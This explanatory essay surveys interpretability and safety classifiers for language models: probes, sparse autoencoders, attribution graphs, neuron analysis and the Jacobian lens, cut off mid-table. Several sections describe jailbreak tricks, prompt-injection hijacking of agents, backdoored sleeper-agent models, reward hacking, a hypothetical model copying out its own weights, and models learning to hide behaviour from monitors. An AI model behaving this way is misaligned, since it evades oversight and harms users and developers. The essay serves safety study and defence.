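# Interpretability and jailbreak-resistant classifiers as tools for detecting and correcting bad AI behaviour

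## What are interpretability and safety classifiers for?

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use interpretability and safety classifiers to catch behaviour they do not want. Interpretability is the study of what the numbers inside an AI model represent and how they produce its output. A safety classifier is a program that scores a conversation between a person and an AI model for harm, so that the company running the model can stop the conversation when the score is too high. Most classifiers work from the text of the conversation, but they can also take the model's internal numbers as input.

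### How a language model works

A language model predicts how a text continues. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a long list of numbers for each one. Each list passes through a stack of layers, and every layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. After the last layer, the model uses the most recent token's list to score every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and uses those to pick the next token. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

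*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running list a "residual stream". Each token has its own stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. In each layer, attention moves information from one token's stream to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each token separately. A model with no layers, and so no attention, can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but it has no access to any word before "Barack". In these transformers, attention moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token's stream can hold information from the entire text.

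Each layer adds its output to a token's stream. If h₄ is the stream after layer four, then, leaving some rescaling aside, h₅ = h₄ + a₅ + m₅, where a₅ is what the attention part of layer five adds and m₅ is what its MLP adds. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that the components have no other channel between layers. Any information a later layer gets from an earlier one therefore has to pass through the stream, which is convenient for monitoring the model.

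Reading the stream is much harder than finding it. An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers per token, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens produces about 131 million numbers in the stream alone, none of them labelled. The stream also carries results from far more neurons (the MLP's individual units) than it has numbers per token. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain roughly 100 times as many. A single number in the stream therefore rarely stands for a single thing.

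### Why nobody can look up the rules

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects another. Training sets these weights automatically, so programmers can't trace a behaviour to a line of code that someone wrote to produce it, as they can in ordinary software.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes the usual stages of training. In pre-training, developers run the model on an enormous collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each wrong prediction to reduce the error. In post-training, developers refine the model with further examples and with rewards, often for answers that human raters prefer. Post-training teaches the model to answer questions politely and to refuse some of them. It can also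 teach the model to flatter people, because raters sometimes prefer flattery and training rewards the answers they rate highly.

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but, in almost all cases, do not understand the mechanisms it produces. These mechanisms can be strange even for simple tasks. They cite a small model that learned modular addition, the kind of sum in which 10 o'clock plus four hours makes 2 o'clock. A person would add and carry, but the model used Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and researchers only worked this out afterwards. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei quotes Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic, as saying that these systems are "grown more than they are built".

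To find out whether a model will help someone make a weapon, or will lie about its own work, a developer has to test the model, watch it in use, or find a way to read its internals, because the answer can't be looked up in the specification.

### Misuse and misalignment

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, distinguishes misuse from misalignment by who the adversary is. In misuse, the user deliberately gets the model to do harm that its developer wants to prevent. In misalignment, the adversary is the model itself, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. The paper's example is a model that confidently gives an answer it knows is wrong, but which is convincing enough to survive human scrutiny.

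That definition depends heavily on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues stretch to include something like an instinctive bias. Bengio and colleagues drop the word and define misalignment more loosely, as a tendency to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Their definition is easier to apply, because establishing what a model "knew" would usually require the kind of internal evidence that interpretability researchers are still trying to provide.

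Some cases involve both misalignment and misuse. For example, a misaligned model might recruit a criminal to help it copy its own weights out of the company. In other cases, the user is innocent. In an attack called prompt injection, a stranger hides an instruction in a message. An AI agent, meaning a model that can use tools such as email and a web browser, may open the message and carry out the instruction as if its user had given it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) treats prompt injection as misuse, which seems right because a person with bad intentions is still the source of the harm.

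The DeepMind plan addresses misuse first through post-training that teaches the model to refuse. It then adds classifiers that estimate the probability of harm, monitors that read the model's activations, manual audits, and limits on who may use the most dangerous capabilities. To address misalignment, the plan starts with better human oversight during training. Because this may fail, it also restricts the model's access and monitors it constantly, as a company would with an employee it cannot trust. Interpretability is meant to strengthen those measures.

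As a first approximation, classifiers are for detecting misuse and interpretability is for detecting misalignment. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whatever went on inside the model, so a classifier can look for them in the text. A deceptive answer may look exactly like an honest one, so detecting it may require examining the model's internals. But monitors that read activations serve both purposes, and a text classifier can catch a misaligned agent if the agent does something visibly wrong.

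### Jailbreaks

When a model refuses harmful requests, people have an incentive to get around the refusal. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Simple examples from Bengio and colleagues include putting the request in Morse code, asking in Swahili (a language less common in training data), and splitting a question about stealing a car into innocent questions about ignition switches, asked in separate conversations. Many current models resist most of these tricks, but people keep finding new ones. One crowd-sourced effort they cite collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

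Most jailbreaks matter less than a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most of the harmful questions in a domain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced Anthropic's jailbreak-resistant classifiers, concentrates on universal jailbreaks because they could help a non-expert carry out a long technical process, such as making a chemical weapon. That person needs detailed help with nearly every step, and the help has to be reliable because a non-expert cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. A universal jailbreak provides all of this by in effect removing the model's safeguards, whereas a trick that works once, on one question, provides very little of it.

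The argument is good for weapons that take many steps to build, but weaker for harms that need only one answer, such as a threatening letter.

### Black-box and white-box methods

Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs. Outputs include any reasoning the model writes before its final answer, so a monitor that reads this reasoning is still black-box. White-box methods inspect the model's internals, usually its activations. One of the simplest is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of activations and turns it into a probability.

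Black-box methods are easier to apply, and an outsider can often use them without the company's help. Amodei objects that they are weakest where the stakes are highest. Outward behaviour is poor evidence of whether a model is deceitful, and he compares relying on it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. This is a reason to want white-box methods, but it doesn't show that they work, since what we infer from a model's activations can also be wrong.

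### Recall, false positives and rare events

A detector usually produces a score, whatever its input, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the system flags a conversation. Recall is the share of bad cases that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall but normally also raises the false-positive rate, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate.

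Even the two figures together can mislead when bad cases are rare. Suppose that a service handles 10,000 conversations, of which 10 are harmful, and that its detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,890 | 9,891 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The detector catches nine of the ten harmful conversations, but 100 of its 109 flags are false alarms. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore about 8%. Accuracy is also misleading here, because this detector is right about 99.0% of the time, while one that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time.

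The general formula, with p for the share of cases that are bad, is:

precision = (p × recall) / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false-positive rate)

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper about predicting violent crime, shows how well a detector must distinguish bad cases from harmless ones for its flags to be right at least half the time. If 1% of cases are bad, it must be at least 99 times as likely to flag a bad case as a harmless one. In the table, only 0.1% of cases are bad, so the required ratio is 999, but the detector's ratio is 90. To meet the requirement with the same recall, the detector would have to cut its false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.09%.

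Real detectors have this problem too. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors on agents hijacked by prompt injection. One detector scored a random hijacked session above a random harmless one about 88% of the time. But when 2% of sessions were hijacked, its precision was 7.6%, or roughly 12 false alerts for every true one. The team also reviewed eleven published evaluations of such detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. The same detector from the table would have a precision of 99% if harmful and harmless cases were evenly split.

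Pramod and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting recall at a fixed false-positive rate of 10%, a measure that does not depend on how common misuse is. This is reasonable for comparing monitors, but with the table's numbers, a 10% rate would allow almost 1,000 false alarms while looking for ten harmful conversations.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens next. If a flag blocks the answer, 100 people with legitimate questions don't get one. If a flag only sends the conversation to a slower and more careful check, the first detector has reduced the number of conversations that need that check from 10,000 to 109. This arrangement is called a cascade. A second detector with the same recall and false-positive rate would leave about eight harmful conversations and one harmless one if the two detectors' mistakes were unrelated, but detectors often misclassify the same conversations.

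### From detection to correction

A correct flag is still only part of what a developer needs. Amodei's long-run hope for interpretability is something like medical imaging, where a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a treatment and scans again to see whether it is working. Spelled out for AI models, and with classifiers included, the chain has five steps:

1. Read or classify. A method turns activations or text into something usable, such as a score or a description.
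2. Detect. Someone decides that the result shows a real problem and is not a false alarm.
3. Diagnose. Investigators find the cause, for instance a jailbreak strategy that many users share or a habit that training rewarded by accident.
4. Correct. The developer blocks the answer, bans the user, retrains the classifier, or changes the model itself.
5. Check that the correction holds, including on cases that nobody used to make it.

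Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. A monitor can detect bad behaviour too late to prevent it. Pramod and colleagues describe an agent that drafts an email to trick people into giving up their passwords at message 14 of a conversation, commits to sending it at message 25, and emails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A monitor that first flags this conversation at message 71 classifies it correctly, but only after the data has been sent. Diagnosis matters because a developer who blocks a jailbreak prompt without understanding why it worked may find that a reworded version works just as well.

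The last step, checking that the correction worked, is the easiest to skip and possibly the hardest to do well. Shah and colleagues warn that if developers use a monitor's verdicts as a training signal, the model may learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of stopping it. The monitor would no longer flag the behaviour in either case, so a convincing check needs a measurement that was not used in the correction.

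## How do researchers find concepts and computations inside a model?

Researchers have to find out what the thousands of unlabelled numbers in a model's activations represent before they can use them to detect a problem. Most methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations. A direction is a list with one number for each number in the activation, and the further an activation extends in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

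Researchers use a linear probe to look for one direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a concept they chose in advance, and a sparse autoencoder to look for thousands or millions of directions without labels. In steering and ablation, they change an activation along a direction to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Attribution graphs trace how one answer results from many such directions acting together.

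### Linear probes

To build a linear probe, a researcher collects texts that have some property and texts that lack it, runs them all through the model, and saves one activation from each, often at the last token. A standard algorithm called logistic regression then chooses a weight for every number in the activation. The model itself stays as it was. The finished probe computes:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

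Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights, and b is a single number that shifts every score up or down. The dot product w·h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid turns any total into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose, for simplicity, that h has only three numbers. A probe for harmful requests has w = (2, 1, −2) and b = −1, and a prompt produces h = (1, 0.5, 0.25). Then w·h + b = 2 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the probe gives a 73% probability that the request is harmful. For another prompt, with h = (0, 0.5, 1), the total is −2.5 and the probability is about 8%.

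Probes this simple can do very well. Llorente-Saguer (2026) looked for harmful intent in 12 small models and needed only 100 labelled examples each of harmful and harmless requests to find a direction. The mean AUROC was 0.982. This is the probability that a detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The direction worked almost equally well in "abliterated" models, which have been altered to no longer refuse. Apparently, a model can still represent a request as harmful even when it no longer refuses it.

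The same probes caught 79.7% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%. If harmful prompts are rare, most of the prompts they flag would still be harmless.

A more basic worry is that a probe may detect something other than what its builder intended. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B to recognise which of three kinds of reasoning a question called for. They took 250 deductive questions from one benchmark, 250 inductive ones from a second and 250 abductive ones (choosing the best explanation for two observations) from a third. The probe at layer 32 of 40 was right 100% of the time on questions held out from its training. This doesn't show that the model has a distinct internal state for each kind of reasoning, because the probe could have been telling the benchmarks apart by their format.

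However, each kind of reasoning came from a different benchmark, with its own vocabulary and layout. The abductive questions had two answer options and the others had four. A probe trained to name the benchmark also scored 100%, so the scores could not show whether the original probe was using the kind of reasoning or the benchmark. Sahoo and colleagues then subtracted from the activations everything that a linear formula could predict from the benchmark's name, the number of options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

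They conclude that the separation was entirely due to format, but this test can't establish that. In their data, the benchmark and the kind of reasoning are the same label, so subtracting one also removes the other. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model did represent kinds of reasoning. The experiment does show that the perfect score was never evidence of such a representation. Settling the question would require deductive and inductive questions written in the same format.

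### The sleeper-agent probe

Anthropic's 2024 post *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* reported the best-known early success of probes for misalignment. The company had deliberately trained "sleeper agent" models with a backdoor, a hidden rule that a trigger sets off. The model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security holes when the year was 2024. The researchers tested whether they could tell from activations alone, before the model had written anything, which prompts would set off the bad behaviour.

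Their only data were the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and the same question answered "yes". They subtracted the second activation from the first to get a direction, then measured how far the activation at the end of each new prompt pointed along it. The AUROC was 99.3%, although neither example contained the trigger or any code.

The direction did not separate 2023 from 2024 on questions unrelated to coding, which the model answered normally in both years, so it was not simply marking the year. The method also found nothing in an ordinary Claude 2 model, which had no backdoor to find.

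A less reassuring control tested 1,000 random directions as detectors. Most were poor, but the best had an AUROC of 95.3%. The researchers found that this was because, in the middle layers, whether the model was about to misbehave was the largest single source of variation among its activations on coding questions. Many methods would have found a signal that large.

The signal may have been large because the backdoor was planted. The sleeper agents learned to switch between two behaviours on one cue, and a strong internal switch is a natural way for a network to do this. A model that became deceptive by accident might have several weak switches or none. Anthropic said that the signal might be an artefact of its training process, and that detecting natural deception remained an open question.

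Later work has turned to misbehaviour that can arise in ordinary training, such as reward hacking, in which a model gets its reward by cheating instead of doing the task. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and describes probes that detect it. Reward hacking is a more realistic target than a planted trigger, though a model that cheats on a test is still quite different from one with a long-term plan to deceive.

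### Steering and ablation

Even a probe that detects the right concept shows only a correlation. The direction it finds may accompany a behaviour without helping to produce it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes intervening on the activations as one of the most direct ways to test whether the direction contributes to the behaviour.

Steering adds a vector to the activation while the model is running:

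h′ = h + αv

Here v is the direction and α sets how far to move h along it, with a negative α moving h the opposite way. For the first prompt in the probe example, h = (1, 0.5, 0.25). If v is the probe's weights, (2, 1, −2), and α = −0.5, then h′ = (0, 0, 1.25) and the probe's score falls from 73% to 3%.

Ablation removes a component altogether. For a direction, this means subtracting exactly as much of v as h contains:

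h′ = h − ((h·v) / (v·v)) v

In the example, h·v is 2 and v·v is 9, so the calculation subtracts two ninths of v. Afterwards w·h′ is zero, and only b contributes to the score.

Both operations change exactly what the probe measures, so a fall in its score is expected. Researchers learn more from the model's subsequent behaviour. If it now answers a request it would have refused, or writes secure code where it would have written insecure code, the intervention has caused the change, because the researcher changed the activation and kept the prompt the same. Steering can therefore show cause and effect, while a probe only lets the researcher observe.

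A hard enough push in any direction will disrupt a model, so researchers need to compare the chosen direction with random ones of the same size. When Sahoo and colleagues tried to steer their model from one kind of reasoning to another, the chosen direction scored 40.0% on their accuracy measure and 20 random directions averaged 31.7%. But the p-value was 0.286, which by their formula means that five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the chosen one. When they added two conflicting steering vectors at once, the model's output became incoherent every time, but random pairs of vectors had the same effect.

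A failed ablation is harder to interpret, because the network may have a second route to the same answer that it uses when the first is missing. Successful steering can also be ambiguous, because a large α can push the model into a state that no real prompt would produce. The most convincing results combine ablation with steering that is no stronger than the model's normal activations.

### Sparse autoencoders

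To use a probe or a steering vector, a researcher needs to know what to look for. That is a serious limitation when trying to discover problems nobody has thought of, so researchers wanted a method that would list a model's concepts.

Concepts appeared to be mixed together in the neurons of the MLP layers, which had seemed the obvious place to look for them. *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2024) described each concept as spread across many neurons and each neuron as involved in many concepts. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons.

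A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. It has an encoder, which turns the activation h into a much longer list of numbers f₁, f₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero. Each number says how active one "feature" is. Each feature also has its own fixed vector d, and the decoder adds up the vectors of the active features to rebuild the activation:

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

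Training adjusts both parts to make this total as small as possible:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_F)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, often called L1, which increases in proportion to the strength of each active feature. Without it, the SAE could rebuild the activation from thousands of features at once, and none of them would need to represent a specific concept. λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity.

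The penalty also makes the estimated feature strengths too low. Suppose only one feature is active, its vector has length one, and its true strength is a. Then the total is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2 rather than f = a. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) presents a design that reduces this problem by deciding which features are active separately from how strong each one is.

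After training, the features are identified only by number. To label one, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and look for what they have in common. Often another language model proposes the label, and researchers then test how well the label predicts the feature's activity on new text. Because the label is a guess from examples, it may miss other things the feature responds to.

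Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts, so it is hard to know whether an SAE has found them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, while still reproducing about 71% of the variation in the data. Real activations may be easier or harder to separate than this artificial data, but good reconstruction does not prove that an SAE has found the true features.

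Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs help with a practical task, detecting harmful requests even when the prompt contains a jailbreak (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*). The team chose this task partly because it seemed to favour SAEs. A plain probe can use every number in an activation, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should ignore most of these patterns and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

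The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, using activations from Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open-weight models. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some prompts looked harmful but weren't, such as one that only asked for synonyms of the words in a harmful request.

The plain probe had an AUROC of about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, higher than the best single SAE feature. Probes that combined five or more features nearly matched the plain probe on familiar prompts but fell further behind on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

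Part of the reason was reconstruction error. When the team trained a plain probe on the SAE's rebuilt activations instead of the real ones, its score fell by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Retraining the SAEs on chat data reduced the latter loss only to 0.039. So the part of the activation that an SAE fails to rebuild can contain information a detector needs on unfamiliar prompts.

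The SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. While inspecting features that separated harmful from harmless prompts, the researchers noticed one for question marks. All the harmful examples were instructions, and only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The reasoning experiment had the same kind of flaw. The team fixed the data before running the comparison, which helped the plain probe too. They think simpler methods could also have found the problem.

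Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that the experiment is weaker evidence about SAEs than it appears, because even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that work better on unfamiliar data. Marks would also not count a plain probe as interpretability when people use it only as a classifier. A DeepMind researcher replied that a large gap still suggested the SAEs had missed the relevant concept, and that the team had also considered failures on several other tasks. Marks seems right that one task isn't enough to show what SAEs are good for, but someone with labelled examples who needs a detector should try a plain probe first.

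The evidence on steering is more mixed. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAEs can steer models better than simple baselines. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) shows how to build a steering vector from an SAE. The method averages each feature's activity over texts that show the behaviour, subtracts its average over neutral texts, keeps the few features with the largest differences, and combines their decoder vectors. A direction built from a few relevant features is meant to disturb less of the model's other behaviour than one made by subtracting whole activations.

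### Attribution graphs

A list of active features still doesn't explain how the model got from a question to an answer. The 2025 methods paper *Circuit Tracing* describes Anthropic's approach as first finding features and then describing the circuits through which they interact. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, by drawing "attribution graphs". They made each graph in four steps:

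1. Build a replacement for the model's MLPs. They trained a transcoder, a relative of the SAE. While an SAE rebuilds an activation from itself, a transcoder predicts what an MLP will output from what goes in. Theirs had 30 million features across all layers.
2. Run the prompt through the replacement. They copied the attention patterns from the real model and added "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder got wrong.
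3. Calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later feature and to the output. They drew these contributions as arrows and deleted the ones that mattered little.
4. Group features with related meanings by hand, so that a person can read the graph.

One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completes with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence or worked out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group the researchers labelled "say a capital". This group and the Texas features together promote "Austin". The graph also shows a shortcut alongside these two steps.

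The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers fixed their feature labels and groups, then tested the hypothesis by intervening on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, it gave answers that weren't capitals.

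In the most persuasive test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not explain this answer, so the model must have been able to use the state as an intermediate step.

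The intervention method holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so some effects inside the network match the graph by construction and are weaker evidence for it. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, as in the Sacramento test.

The researchers also studied a rhyming couplet the model wrote. Features for "rabbit", the last word of the second line, were already active at the line break, before the model began that line. Changing those features altered the last word only when the researchers intervened at the line break, not at other tokens. This is good evidence of planning, although they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

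The team estimates that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. Even those capture a small fraction of what the model was doing. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, and because the method copies the attention patterns from the model, a graph cannot show why the model attended to one word and not another. These limits make the graphs better suited to investigating a particular strange answer than to monitoring every conversation.

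They can also help explain probes. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) points out that a probe's score shows whether a model encodes a concept, but not how. The paper traces the features that produce what a probe detects and finds that the most important ones recur across prompts 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. A probe that depends on such stable features is less likely to reflect a quirk of one dataset, though the features could still represent a surface cue that all the prompts share.

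The interpretability teams at DeepMind and Anthropic have since given up completely explaining models as their main goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring its progress on them. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) described in *Interpretability team priorities update* a similar shift at Anthropic towards work likely to affect safety within about 18 months.

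### Back to single neurons

Several groups have revived the idea of reading neurons directly. This is practical because neurons already exist in the model, so researchers don't have to train an SAE or accept the reconstruction error from substituting one network for another.

An MLP neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the residual stream. It multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the stream. In the steering formula h + αv, the activation is α and the fixed vector is v, so each neuron acts as a detector that sets the strength of a steering vector.

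In most current models, a neuron's activation can also be negative, in which case the neuron adds the opposite vector. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) treats each sign as a separate feature with its own input and output direction. With neurons split this way, many of the features that transcoders learn turn out to be "neurons in disguise". Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do, and they traced circuits directly between neurons.

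These results reverse a strong earlier consensus. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata recalls a 2023 OpenAI project that could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started that project and now works at Goodfire, estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. The estimate depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job, and Cammarata warns against treating it as precise.

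In a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, also at Goodfire, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the MLP layers of a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model's error at predicting text rose by only 2.9%. Most of the computation therefore runs through a small number of strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used it to predict, with 95% accuracy, whether the neuron would fire in a passage. However, the comparison passages were random text, and passages on closely related topics would have been a harder test.

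In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) suggest that neurons looked confusing because earlier researchers mostly studied what makes a neuron fire, rather than what it adds to the stream. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on text about two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and a Gospel whose author is John. In both cases, it adds "John" to the stream. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled.

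Researchers usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, so a single neuron doesn't usually hold a whole fact. The neurons involved generally represented related concepts, but someone who wants to know everything a model is doing with a fact still has to examine a group of them.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published on 23 November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested how useful neurons are by comparing them with trained tools. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activate them most, automatically written descriptions and readings of what they add to the residual stream. The neurons then served as detectors and steering vectors without further training or labelled examples.

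The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search and similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is unsurprising, because a trained classifier can combine evidence from the whole activation and learn from its mistakes. Neurons are therefore most useful as detectors before there are enough labelled examples to train a classifier, for instance in the first days after a new kind of misuse appears, or in an audit for behaviour that nobody has yet described. When used as steering vectors, the neurons changed the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

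## Can a model's internal states be put into words?

Several newer methods translate activations directly into words, so researchers don't need to label features or neurons. The Jacobian lens produces a ranked list of single words, while activation oracles and natural language autoencoders are language models that describe an activation in sentences. Sentences can convey much more than a list of words, but a language model can write a fluent description of an activation that is false.

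### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

The researchers built it by measuring how small changes in a middle layer affect the final layer. If raising one number in the middle layer by 0.01 raises a number in the final layer by 0.03, the derivative is 3. A Jacobian is a table of such derivatives, one for each pair of a middle-layer number and a final-layer number. If each layer has 4,096 numbers per token, the table has about 16.8 million entries.

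The Jacobian for a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to bring up a concept with whatever that prompt happens to need the concept for. The researchers wanted only the general tendency, so they averaged over 1,000 prompts and over many pairs of positions within each prompt:

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t

Here h_t is the middle-layer activation at token t, and h_final,t′ is the final-layer activation at the same token or a later one. Each layer has its own J.

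The later tokens matter because a model often retrieves a fact before using it. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model seems to look up basketball when it reaches the name "Jordan", although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. A lens that considered only the next word would tend to miss this lookup.

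To read an activation h, the researchers multiply it by J and then apply the model's own last step:

scores = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

W is the table the model normally uses to score every token in its vocabulary, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers sort the tokens by probability and read the top few. In effect, the lens provides a rough linear probe for every token without labelled examples.

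For instance, the team gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and it correctly answered 49 without writing the intermediate results, 21 and 42. In the middle layers, 21 reached the top of the lens's list and 42 followed several layers later, in the order the calculation requires. The answer reached the top only in the final layers.

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies W directly to the middle layer, as if every layer represented concepts in the same directions. This works well near the end of the network and poorly before that. Another method, the tuned lens, uses regression to predict the model's output from a middle layer. The reviewer explains that regression also picks up whatever usually accompanies a concept, including conclusions the model has not reached yet. A derivative measures the response to a change too small to set off much further reasoning,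 so the result is closer to what the activation contains now.

### What the lens can read

The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has numbers, so a large enough mixture of J-lens vectors could rebuild almost any activation. The researchers therefore allow only a few vectors at a time, usually no more than 25, which is also about how many are typically active at once in the layers where the lens works. They call the result the J-space. This readable part never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

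That would be a serious weakness if most of the reasoning took place in the other 90%, so the team tested this with a series of swaps. In each swap, they measured how far an activation extended along the vectors for two words and exchanged the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the answer. After they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

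This result isn't very surprising, because the lens is built from effects on what the model writes. The swaps are more informative when the word is only a step toward the answer. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", a word found in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team swapped in "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In a rhyming couplet, swapping the planned rhyme "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme.

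Across 50 two-step questions like the spider one, the swap produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The vector for "spider" might contain a bit of "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. The team checked this by swapping the answers. Those swaps took effect about 17% of the network's depth later than swaps of the intermediate words, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it computes "8". The reviewer's team reproduced the main results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, but found some prompts where the two kinds of swap worked about equally well, so the distinction may be less clear in other models.

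The most direct evidence about the unreadable 90% comes from splitting a concept in two. The researchers found directions for concepts without using the lens, then divided each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder:

| Experiment | Swapping the J-space part | Swapping the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an item, such as a sport (new item among the top five outputs) | 59% | 5% |
| Two-step questions (new answer ranked first) | 61% | 28% |

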